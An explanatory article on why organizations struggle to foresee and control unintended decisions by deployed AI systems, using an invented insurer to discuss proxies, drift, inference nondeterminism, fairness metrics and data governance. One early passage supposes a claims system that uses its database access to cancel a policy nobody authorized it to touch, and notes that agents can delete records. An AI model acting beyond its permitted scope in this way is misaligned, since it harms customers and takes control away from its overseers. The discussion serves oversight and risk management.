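# Why organizations struggle to anticipate and control unintended AI decisions in deployed systems

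## What an unintended AI decision is, and how organizations try to prevent one

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort applications, set prices, answer customers and, increasingly, carry out tasks in other software. An unintended AI decision is an output or action that the people responsible for the system would have prevented if they had foreseen it. The term covers scores and recommendations as well as final decisions, because a score determines the outcome when staff simply follow it.

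The definition depends on what the people in charge of the system intended. If managers knew that a system would refuse valid claims and deployed it anyway because refusals save money, the refusals are intended, however objectionable, and better foresight would not prevent them. Errors within an accepted rate are harder to classify, but each one counts as unintended because a manager may accept that a small share of decisions will be wrong and still want to prevent every wrong decision.

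An imaginary insurer receives 100,000 claims a month. Its model scores each claim, and software flags a claim for refusal if its score is above a cutoff. In a normal month, the software flags 10,000 claims.

### Four kinds of unintended decision

A plain error is a decision that conflicts with the ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome it can be checked against. For example, the insurer's policies cover burst pipes but not floods. If the model scores a burst-pipe claim as a flood claim, the insurer refuses a customer it meant to pay. People make such mistakes too, but *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) warns that a single fault in an automated process can affect the whole customer base at once, whereas a clerk who regularly makes mistakes affects only the files on one desk.

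A decision can also meet the stated target and defeat the purpose behind it. Organizations often cannot measure what they care about, so they give the system a measurable substitute, or proxy. Caetano and colleagues describe a grocery campaign meant to maximize sales that ends up promoting only unhealthy food, a result the marketing manager probably never intended and never thought to rule out. Our insurer could have the same problem if it asked for shorter handling times. If refusing a claim closes the file faster than paying it, a system that refuses more claims will look better in reports on handling time.

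An action may be justified and still fall outside the permitted scope. Suppose the insurer allows the system only to mark claims, but the system has access to the customer database and cancels the policy of a claimant whose invoice looks forged. Even if the invoice is forged, nobody authorized the cancellation. This risk is greater with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools, for example to run code or change records.

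Finally, a harmful pattern may be visible only across many decisions. Suppose 5,000 of the monthly claims come from one district and the system marks 900 of them, or 18 percent. It marks 9,100 of the other 95,000, just under 10 percent. A reviewer who opens any single refusal from the district may find a defensible reason for it. The gap may also have an innocent cause, such as a different mix of policies, so only further checking can show whether the pattern is harmful.

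Different checks catch different kinds of unintended decision. Comparing decisions with correct answers finds plain errors, but it misses a defeated purpose if the "correct" answers come from the same faulty target. Restricting access to the database prevents the unauthorized cancellation but not the skewed refusal rate. The categories can overlap. If the model misreads the invoices of one district's main repair firm, each resulting refusal is a plain error, and together the refusals form a pattern.

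Deliberate misuse by outsiders is a separate problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, separates malicious use from malfunctions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse from mistakes, from misaligned systems (those that pursue goals other than the intended ones) and from structural risks. A fraudster who studies the insurer's model to get forged claims past it will adapt to each new defense, unlike an accident such as a burst pipe. Careless or improvised use by the insurer's own staff is still part of the subject, because an employee who tries the claims model on job applicants means no harm, and the organization could have expected someone to try it.

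### Models, systems and learned behavior

An organization controls an AI model and the system built around it in different ways, but people often blur the two by saying that "the AI" refused a claim. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between model and system ambiguous in many of them. They propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its parameters (the numbers set during training) and the architecture that determines how a computer calculates with them. A system adds an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the parts. Under this definition, a system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request to a language model) is part of the system, and so is a database that the system retrieves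 documents from.

For questions of control, it makes sense to treat the data, people and procedures around the model as part of the system too. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical" because who operates them, and in what setting, affects the result. The insurer's model produces only a score. A manager who lowers the cutoff increases the number of refusals without changing the model's parameters, and the insurer's procedures determine whether anyone reads a marked claim before the letter goes out. An investigator who inspects only the model may therefore find nothing wrong.

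In older software, a programmer writes rules by hand, such as "refuse if the policy lapsed before the date of the damage". An auditor can read the rule and trace a refusal back to it. A trained model gets its behavior from examples. An algorithm repeatedly compares the model's outputs with past cases and adjusts numerical weights to reduce the mistakes. If the insurer trains the model on its own past refusals, the model will tend to reproduce whatever was wrong with them.

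Hand-written rules also go wrong, and software applies a bad rule just as rigidly, but someone reading the code can find it. A large model usually has no such line of code, so people must infer its behavior mostly from tests. NIST lists several ways in which AI risks differ from those of traditional software, including less developed testing standards, greater difficulty in predicting how large models fail, and an inability to predict or detect side effects "beyond statistical measures". Automation of either kind also removes a safeguard that managers may never have written down. Front-line staff, as Caetano and colleagues observe, use discretion when instructions are unclear or don't cover a case, while a machine pursues the objective it has.

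### Why the same input can give different outputs

Language models often give different answers to the same question, though many people expect a computer to give the same one each time. One reason is that the output is chosen partly at random. A model builds text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a score for every candidate at each step. The software then normally picks at random among the candidates, favoring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to pick a lower-scoring candidate. At temperature zero, the software always picks the candidate with the highest score, which should remove the variation.

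In practice, some variation remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces it to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. If two candidate words have nearly equal scores, that difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the text that follows.

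Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens by running a small language model on identical inputs, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19 percent), always where the two leading scores were nearly equal. Because an answer contains many steps, even rare changes can affect many answers. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, 53.8 percent of generated answers differed in at least one token between the two conditions, and retraining the model to favor its top token more strongly reduced this only to 38.1 percent. In one setup, batching changed the scores at more than half of the steps for inputs of 256 tokens but at none for inputs of 512, so a team that tested only the longer inputs would have concluded that its system was perfectly repeatable.

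A language model's output can change when a prompt is repeated, and it changes more often when the prompt is slightly reworded. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports experiments on two small, older models at temperature zero. About 24 percent of one model's runs gave distinct outputs when the prompt was repeated exactly, compared with 57 percent when it was slightly altered. Outputs can differ in wording without changing the decision, and a simple scoring model that reads fixed fields from a form will usually vary far less than a chatbot. Still, an insurer that uses a language model to read claims cannot assume that a rerun will reproduce a disputed refusal, so it needs to keep the original output. Repeatability also does not make a decision correct, since a fully repeatable system can refuse the same valid claim every time.

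### Distribution shift

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization whose definition of an AI system many laws and standards follow, distinguishes the input used to build a system from the input the system receives in operation. Distribution shift occurs when the cases a model handles in use differ from those on which the developer trained or tested it. When the difference develops over time after release, it is called drift.

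The shift can take two forms. The mix of cases can change, as when the insurer trained its model mostly on claims for houses and then starts selling to tenants, whose claims were rare in the training data. The right answer for the same kind of case can also change, as when a court rules that a common exclusion is invalid, so claims that the insurer used to refuse correctly are now valid. More data from before the ruling would not help the model judge these claims, because the old answers are now wrong.

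An organization can also cause a shift through its own choices. Caetano and colleagues use the term "domain creep" for the habit of moving a system into a setting that feels similar enough, often because managers want to extend something that worked. Human teams who take on a new line of business ask each other questions and adjust. A model trained without travel claims still scores them as it would a burst pipe, and nothing in the score shows that the training data lacked such claims. The result can be a silent failure, in which the system keeps running and returns outputs that look valid but are wrong.

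### Who builds, uses and oversees a system

A developer builds or trains a model. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or products. A supplier is any outside organization that provides the deployer with a model, data or a finished product, and a regulator is a public authority that sets or enforces rules. One organization can hold several of these roles. If the insurer trains its own model, it is both developer and deployer. If it buys claims software from a firm that built the product on another company's language model, at least three organizations contribute to each refusal.

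The EU's AI Act uses somewhat different terms, which are defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A "provider" develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The provider also sets the "intended purpose" through its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose, so a product can perform well by this definition even if it works badly for the purpose its deployer has in mind.

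Developers and deployers also know different things. NIST notes that developers often lack information about how others will use their systems, while deployers may not recognize that their particular use carries risks the developer never considered. They can also change different things. The language model's developer can retrain it but has probably never seen the insurer's claims, while the insurer sees the claims and can move the cutoff but cannot retrain the developer's model.

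### The control chain

Organizations try to keep a system to its purpose through a sequence of steps. They try to anticipate what the system will do before release, then control it after release by observing what it does and changing it.

| Step | What the organization does | At the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| State the aim | Writes down what the system is for, what counts as failure and what it may not do | Refuse invalid claims, pay valid ones, leave policies untouched |
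| Gather data | Collects cases that resemble those the system will meet | Past claims with their final outcomes, including appeals |
| Test | Compares outputs with correct answers on cases kept out of training | Recent claims that senior assessors have decided |
| Release | Decides whether, where and for how many cases to start | One region first, with the old process on standby |
| Observe | Tracks inputs, outputs, complaints and outcomes | Refusal rates by district, successful appeals |
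| Diagnose | Looks for the cause of a suspicious result | Is it the model, the cutoff or a new claim form? |
| Intervene | Corrects, restricts or stops the system | Rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version, and a fresh look at past refusals |

In practice, these steps overlap and repeat. NIST recommends testing throughout a system's life, and an intervention such as retraining produces a changed model that needs its own test. Observation is also difficult. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of workshops and literature, lists detecting drift and declining performance among the barriers to monitoring.

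How far an organization can rely on control after release depends on how severe the harm is and whether it can be undone. For many risks, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* favors a strategy of "observe and mitigate", which means releasing in stages, watching for problems and aiming stricter measures at those that occur. It argues that there is little evidence to guide precautions against problems nobody has seen yet, and that their drawbacks can outweigh their benefits. It makes an exception for harms that could significantly damage humanity, because those are too severe to wait for evidence. A wrongly refused insurance claim is far less severe, but similar reasoning applies. The harder a harm is to undo, the more an organization has to do before release to prevent it. If somebody notices the error, the insurer can pay the claim late, with interest, but it can't undo the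 months a family spent in a flooded house. An agent may also delete records that nobody can restore.

Without a stated aim, testers can't decide which answers are right, and the people who watch the live system can't tell an improvement from a fault. A fall in the refusal rate from 10 percent to 8, for example, is an improvement for an insurer that wanted fewer wrongful refusals but a problem for one that wanted to catch more fraud.

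## Turning aims and principles into requirements that can be tested

Few organizations start from an aim as definite as "refuse invalid claims and pay valid ones". Many start from a principle such as "treat customers fairly". Everyone in the company can support that principle because it doesn't specify what anyone has to do. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared ethics guidelines from companies, research institutions and public bodies. The guidelines converged on five principles (transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy) but differed substantially on what those principles mean and how to apply them.

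Since a model lacks the discretion of front-line staff, someone has to spell out in advance what a principle requires. Caetano and colleagues warn that managers may not be used to stating objectives that precisely, and that developers who don't know the business may misread what managers ask for.

### From policy document to release rule

Suppose the insurer's board adopts "we treat customers fairly" as policy and asks for proof that the claims system complies. Staff have to rewrite the principle several times before anyone can test it, and each rewrite involves a choice the board never discussed.

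| Step | At the invented insurer | What somebody decides | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | "We treat customers fairly" | That fairness matters | Nothing yet |
| Requirement | The system must not refuse valid claims much more often in one district than elsewhere | That fairness concerns refusals, and that districts are the groups to compare | Slow payment, confusing letters, differences by age or disability |
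| Metric | The share of valid claims that the software flags for refusal, by district | That senior assessors' verdicts count as correct | Mistakes that the assessors share with the model |
| Threshold | No district's share may exceed 1.5 times the share elsewhere | How much inequality to tolerate | Any gap below the line |
| Test | Assessors decide a sample of recent claims again without seeing the model's score | Which months to sample, and how many claims | Rare kinds of claim, and whatever changes later |
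| Release rule | If a district fails, staff decide its claims until the team fixes the model | Who bears the cost of a failure | The difference between a narrow pass and a clear one |

A policy loses most of its original meaning when it becomes a requirement. A customer who waits six months for a payment may feel unfairly treated, but the insurer's tests will never detect this. Keeping the wording broad does not solve the problem. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) cites a requirement that a loan system "must ensure that applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". A developer cannot tell from this what to measure. Read literally, it might even forbid the lender to consider income, which the article lists as a legitimate ground for a loan decision.

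The metric depends on knowing which claims were valid. Successful appeals would be the cheapest evidence, but relying on them would count every refused customer who doesn't appeal as correctly refused. If people in one district appeal less often, perhaps because they have less time or less confidence in writing formal letters, the district will look better treated than it is. Paying senior assessors to reassess a sample of claims costs more, but the sample can include customers who never appealed.

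The same decisions can pass or fail a threshold depending on which rate is compared. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80% rule", under which an employer should accept applicants from any group at no less than 80 percent of the rate for the most accepted group. In the earlier example, the software flagged 18 percent of claims from one district and just under 10 percent of the rest. If the insurer borrowed the employment rule and compared the shares of claims it did not flag, the software would pass easily, with 82 percent for the district against about 90 percent for the rest. It would fail if the insurer compared the shares of claims flagged, because the district's rate was nearly twice as high.

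Sample size matters too. Suppose the software wrongly flags 4 percent of valid claims in the district and 2 percent elsewhere. If the assessors check 100 valid claims from each group, they can expect about four mistakes in the district and two elsewhere, but in roughly one test out of seven, the district will have fewer mistakes by chance. With 2,000 valid claims from each group, that would almost never happen.

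Without a release rule, the test produces only a number for people to discuss. Boufaied and colleagues found that teams often prioritized model performance, deadlines and missing features over fairness. If the insurer agrees on the rule before the results arrive, a team under commercial pressure will find it harder to explain away a failure.

### When the target is a proxy

The insurer can at least have people check whether a claim was valid. Where no such check is possible, developers use a proxy instead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents the effects of a proxy in commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for programs offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

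The health systems wanted to help the patients who would benefit most. Medical records can't show that benefit directly, because it depends on how the same patient would fare with and without the program. The health systems therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the developers predicted next year's medical costs as a measure of need. These substitutions were reasonable because sicker people's care does cost more on average, insurance records track costs well, and saving money was part of the programs' purpose.

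Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the risk scores, costs, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Although the software did not use race as an input, Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

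Testing how accurately the software predicted cost would not have revealed this bias. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. The bias came from the gap between cost and need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent on average $1,801 less per year on Black patients, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. To explain the lower spending, the researchers point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system itself.

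The study's best-known figure, an increase from 17.7 to 46.5 percent in the share of Black patients among those automatically selected, comes from a simulation. To estimate the size of the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The increase measures how far the selection was from one based on equal illness, but it is easy to mistake for the effect of a new target, which the simulation did not test.

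In a separate test of new targets, the researchers trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0 percent when the model predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of target nearly doubled the share, even though all three models predicted every outcome reasonably well. The patients the chronic-conditions model picked accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for those the cost model picked, so a manager who looked only at costs would have preferred the more biased model.

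These figures describe software from more than a decade ago. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. Commenting later on the case, Kusner and Loftus recommend that developers draw a map of causes before choosing a target. A developer without data on access to health care should still write down how poor access would affect costs. That exercise could have exposed the weakness of cost as a proxy before anyone trained a model.

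Language models are also trained on proxies. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings from users as one signal in training GPT-4o, but a thumbs-up only shows that the user liked an answer, which may or may not have been good.

### Why two fairness requirements can conflict

A team can choose a sensible target, measure it correctly and still find that it cannot meet two reasonable requirements at once. A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, made this clear. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

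Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and that one followed from the other. The argument uses four quantities, each calculated separately for every group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who really belong in the flagged category, such as defendants who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who really belong there.
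- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people who belong there but escape the flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not belong there but receive the flag anyway.

One equation connects them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting people. The base rate and the false negative rate determine how many people the tool flags correctly, and the positive predictive value then determines how many it flags wrongly. Dividing the number flagged wrongly by the number who should not be flagged gives the false positive rate.

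A tool might have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, meaning that 80 percent of its flags are correct and it misses 20 percent of the people it should flag. In a group with a base rate of 50 percent, 500 people should be flagged and the tool catches 400 of them. Since 80 percent of its flags are correct, it also wrongly flags 100 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 20 percent. In a group with a base rate of 20 percent, the tool catches 160 of 200 people and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 5 percent. A person who should not be flagged is four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

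Adjusting the tool to reduce false positives makes it miss more of the people it is supposed to catch. Lowering the 50 percent group's false positive rate to 5 percent with the same PPV would mean missing 80 percent of them. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool flags no one wrongly. In the COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, the recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants.

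The insurer could run into the same conflict. Suppose that, both in the district and elsewhere, 80 percent of the model's flags are correct and it catches 80 percent of the invalid claims. The 900 flagged claims in the district then include 180 of the 4,100 valid claims there, or 4.4 percent. The 9,100 flagged claims elsewhere include 1,820 of the 85,900 valid ones, or 2.1 percent. The system fails the insurer's threshold because 4.4 is more than 1.5 times 2.1. The same system would have passed if the team had instead required flags to be equally reliable in every district, which is just as natural a reading of "treat customers fairly".

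An organization cannot use mathematics alone to choose between these requirements. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that the effect of an error depends on how people use the score. If a flag leads to a harsher sentence or a refused claim, errors harm the people wrongly flagged, which is a reason to compare false positive rates. In the hospital program, a flag brought extra care, so errors harmed the sick patients whom the software missed.

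Base rates can mislead too, because an organization calculates them from its own records. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch each group. If the insurer's investigators have always examined claims from one district more closely, they will have found more invalid claims there, even if customers elsewhere cheat just as often.

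### Can principles guide these choices?

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published high-level principles for AI and noted that many closely resemble the principles of medical ethics. He argues that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of improving their patients' health and have a legal duty to them, whereas a private developer's main duty is to shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of professional norms, as well as ethics committees and precedents that turn principles into everyday practice. Negligent doctors can also lose their license, which software engineers usually don't need to practice.

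Mittelstadt calls fairness an "essentially contested concept", meaning that people can hold conflicting views of it rationally and in good faith. Agreement on the word can hide that disagreement until someone has to write a requirement. Agreement on a principle also doesn't justify the rules people derive from it, so each step from principle to rule needs its own justification. Every member of the insurer's board, for example, may support fairness without having any view on whether to compare districts or age groups, or on why a ratio of 1.5 is acceptable and 1.6 is not.

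Defenders of principles accept much of this but argue that principles become useful once an organization has procedures for applying them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) concedes that AI principles are vague and provide little accountability, but proposes them as the standard for internal audits before release. Auditors would examine how the system could fail to meet each principle the company has declared. In *From AI ethics principles to practices* (2024), Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas propose that an independent ethics board with members from several interested groups interpret the principles and derive specific criteria from them. They designed the method for defence, but an insurer could set up a similar board.

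Such procedures partly answer the objection, because they make somebody responsible for justifying each step. They can't remove the disagreement about what is fair, but they can reveal it before release. Principles may also affect decisions that no rule covers, since a developer who cares about fairness may look for problems that a checklist omits. This is compatible with a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) that Mittelstadt himself cites. It found that the mere existence of a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behavior, but that codes did have an effect when organizations made them part of their culture and enforced them.

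*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether a code of ethics by itself changes decisions. The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is a large professional body whose code is meant to be a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company and decide what they would do in 11 situations, such as whether to take code home against company policy. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The ACM code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals.

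The result is weaker evidence against codes of ethics than it may appear. A sample of 168 could miss a modest effect, and the choices participants reported may differ from what they would do at work. The comparison group also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a written code with a general reminder rather than with no reminder. In some situations, the code of ethics also had little room to change decisions. When asked about taking code home, 27 of the 29 students who saw the code of ethics chose to stay at the office, as did 32 of the 34 who did not.

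One side result suggests that examples may influence people more than general rules do. A scenario about software that cheats a test resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and 19 students mentioned recognizing it. None of them agreed to write the software, a statistically significant difference from the other students. Students who knew the story may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. For the insurer, it would be a reason to put past cases of wrongly refused customers next to the written requirement.

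### How teams translate principles in practice

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many participants had never tested for fairness, and those who had often did so after a public incident or because one colleague insisted. By contrast, studies since 2023 describe established procedures, specialized roles and, for some staff, performance targets that reward good documentation. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 found teams looking for bias while they were still formulating the problem, which is the stage at which the developers of the hospital software settled on cost.

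Boufaied and colleagues' interviews with 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries are less encouraging. Some participants confused fairness with accuracy. One AI researcher considered a model fair if its accuracy was above 80 percent. The insurer could meet that standard by treating the large majority of its customers correctly, however it treated those in one small district. Practitioners described cleaning and balancing data, but they applied such methods inconsistently and documented fairness requirements poorly. From the 13th interview onward, every participant reported having no formal technique for promoting fairness.

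Differences in who took part may explain much of the contrast. Boufaied and colleagues left the word "fairness" out of their recruitment messages to avoid attracting people with a special interest in the topic, and most of their participants worked in teams of 4 to 12. Many studies in the review focus on people who already work on responsible AI, and only nine of the 161 studies had participants from Asia. The review also relies mostly on what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence that procedures have become more common, but weaker evidence that they prevent unfair decisions.

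Regulation has not guaranteed competent testing either. Deng and colleagues report that organizations in finance, health care and human resources often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave the job to people with the necessary expertise. Some obstacles lie outside the firm. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority consulted companies on a plan to help firms test AI under real conditions, and its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (FS25/5, 2025) covers 67 responses. Respondents said they lacked guidance on how to put principles such as fairness, robustness and safety into practice and how to measure them.

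Their questions concerned the middle rows of the insurer's table. They asked which metrics define the right outcome, whether 90 percent accuracy is enough or a firm needs 95, and how the answer should vary between uses. They also asked whether a model can be released once it performs as well as a human or must be significantly better. Some said that without explicit guidelines, firms err on the side of caution or leave the decision to internal committees, which may concentrate too much on worst cases. The document summarizes opinions, not FCA policy. Only 15 of the 67 respondents were regulated firms, and the others included consultancies and AI companies, some of which could profit from demand for testing and advice.

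The FCA went ahead with the program, planning to start working with a first group of firms in October 2025, and promised to publish an evaluation after about 12 months. Some respondents also wanted it to publish benchmarks, such as the range of performance seen in similar systems. A benchmark could help the insurer set its threshold, but the insurer would still have to decide whose refusals to compare and whose verdict on a claim counts as correct.

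## Gaps in data governance

An insurer's model receives an assessor's verdict on a claim as one database entry among many, such as the date of the damage and the amount. Whether the insurer can rely on an entry depends on who made it, when and why. Data governance means settling such questions for all the data an organization uses and keeping the answers current. This includes maintaining data lineage, the record of where data came from and what people or programs did to it.

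| What to establish | A question for the invented insurer | What can happen if nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Did the customer or a call-center clerk supply the date of damage? | Staff treat a guess as a fact |
| Permission | May the insurer train a model on customers' medical letters? | It may have to discard the model |
| Meaning | Is it the date the pipe burst or the date the customer noticed? | Two departments fill in the same field differently |
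| Quality | How many dates are missing or wrong? | The model learns from the errors |
| Lineage | Which tables and calculations produced the number the model reads? | Nobody can trace a fault to its cause |
| Access | Who can read the field, and who can change it? | Private details leak, or a well-meant correction breaks the model |
| Retention | When must the insurer delete a claim, and where are the copies? | Deleted records remain in the training data |
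| Owner | Who approves changes to the claim form? | The form changes and the model's team never hears of it |

The insurer originally collected these fields to pay claims, and an approximate date was good enough as long as a clerk could phone the customer about it.

### From a faulty field to a normal-looking refusal

Suppose the insurer's claim form requires a date of damage. When a customer can't give one, the software fills in the first day of cover. The error is easy to overlook because that date falls within the policy period.

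Overnight, another program matches the claims to the policy records and calculates the number of days between the start of cover and the damage. For customers who didn't know the date of the damage, the result is always zero. A true zero is a reasonable warning sign, since some people buy insurance after the damage has happened. Assessors who saw the zero in earlier years therefore refused many of these customers' claims, and their refusals became the labels that the model is trained to predict. Because zeros and refusals often occur together in the training data, the model gives a zero a large weight. Testing doesn't reveal the mistake because the test claims come from the same database.

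A customer comes home from a month abroad to a burst pipe and truthfully tells her insurer that she doesn't know when it happened, but her claim record gives the date of damage as the day her cover began. The model gives the claim a high score, and the insurer refuses it because of that date. The error is hard to notice because the date has the right format, the score is in the usual range, and assessors have given the same reason for years. Only the recording of her phone call would show that she never gave a date.

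Some kinds of model can't handle missing values, so developers often replace them with defaults. *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a paper on a data-checking tool from Amazon, warns that a badly chosen default can change a model's predictions unexpectedly. The insurer could have avoided the problem by adding "unknown" to the form, but the form's designer would have needed to know that a model would one day use the answers.

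### Labels that record decisions instead of outcomes

Past decisions on claims are convenient training labels because an insurer already has one for every old claim, whereas finding out what really happened takes an investigation. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), an interview study, includes a practitioner who worked on credit assessment in India and estimated that 10 to 15 percent of insurers' past decisions on claims were wrong. The practitioner said that nobody could go back and correct them, but also that two people may disagree about whether to accept a claim, so some of the decisions counted as wrong may reflect differences of opinion.

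Wrong labels also distort any test that relies on them. If 12 percent of the recorded verdicts were wrong, a model that judged every claim correctly would score 88 percent, while one that reproduced every recorded verdict, including the wrong ones, would score 100 percent.

Organizations sometimes label cases that nobody has checked. According to *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of money laundering controls at the Norwegian insurer Fremtind, staff resolve 99.9 percent of claims without an investigation and treat them as legitimate. Most of them probably are, but the label "legitimate" doesn't distinguish claims that investigators cleared from claims they never examined.

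Good documentation can keep a decision distinct from the evidence for it. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) recommends that dataset makers describe who chose the labels and how they produced them, and flag labels that depend on personal discretion or on a proxy, such as cost in place of medical need. An insurer could store each decision and the evidence for it in separate fields, so that no program later treats "refused without investigation" as "invalid".

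### Differences between training data and live data

Even with correct labels, a model can fail if the live system prepares its inputs differently from the training system, a fault that engineers call training-serving skew. Different teams often write the code for the two systems. At an insurer, for example, analysts prepare years of old claims in one large batch, and software engineers write a faster program that prepares each new claim as it arrives. If the first program stores a cause of damage as "BurstPipe" and the second stores it as "burstpipe", a person sees the same word, but the model still returns a score and may treat the second spelling as a category absent from its training data.

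A model can also learn from records that were completed after the decision was made. An insurer's archive, for example, shows which claim files contain a police report, but these reports arrive weeks after the claim. A model trained on the archive may learn that a burglary claim without a report is suspicious, and then rate every new burglary claim as highly suspicious because no report has arrived yet. To prevent this, engineers rebuild each old claim as it stood on the day of the decision.

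Many firms now use a feature store, a shared database that supplies the same calculated fields for training and for live use. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends feature stores and shared code because they guarantee identical processing, which removes the need to test for mismatches. But correct code can still deliver an old value, as *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out. If the insurer updates each customer's number of recent claims once a night, a customer who files three claims in an afternoon will appear to have filed none until that night's update.

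Shared code doesn't prevent failures when the data in use differs from the training data. Sambasivan and colleagues describe models for detecting eye disease that developers had trained on clean images. In use, small specks of dust on the images made the models fail.

*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023) found that training-serving skew is common and that many teams lack support for detecting it, a problem that appeared in seven of the 50 studies it reviewed. The paper also counts drift after release as training-serving skew, so the finding doesn't show how often data preparation code is the cause.

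### How decisions shape the next training set

The insurer's decisions determine what it can learn next, because once it refuses a flagged claim and closes the file, nobody investigates further. As in the earlier example, suppose 80 percent of the 10,000 monthly flags are correct and the other 2,000 flagged claims are valid. If 100 of those 2,000 customers appeal successfully, the database will contain 100 known mistakes and 9,900 refusals that appear correct. Managers will believe that 99 percent of flags are right when the true figure is 80 percent.

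At the next retraining, the remaining 1,900 valid claims serve as examples of invalid ones. Similar claims then get higher scores, the insurer refuses more of them, and those refusals enter the following training set. The mislabeled claims also make it hard to replace the model with a better one. If a new model recommended paying all 1,900, the test would count each one as a missed invalid claim.

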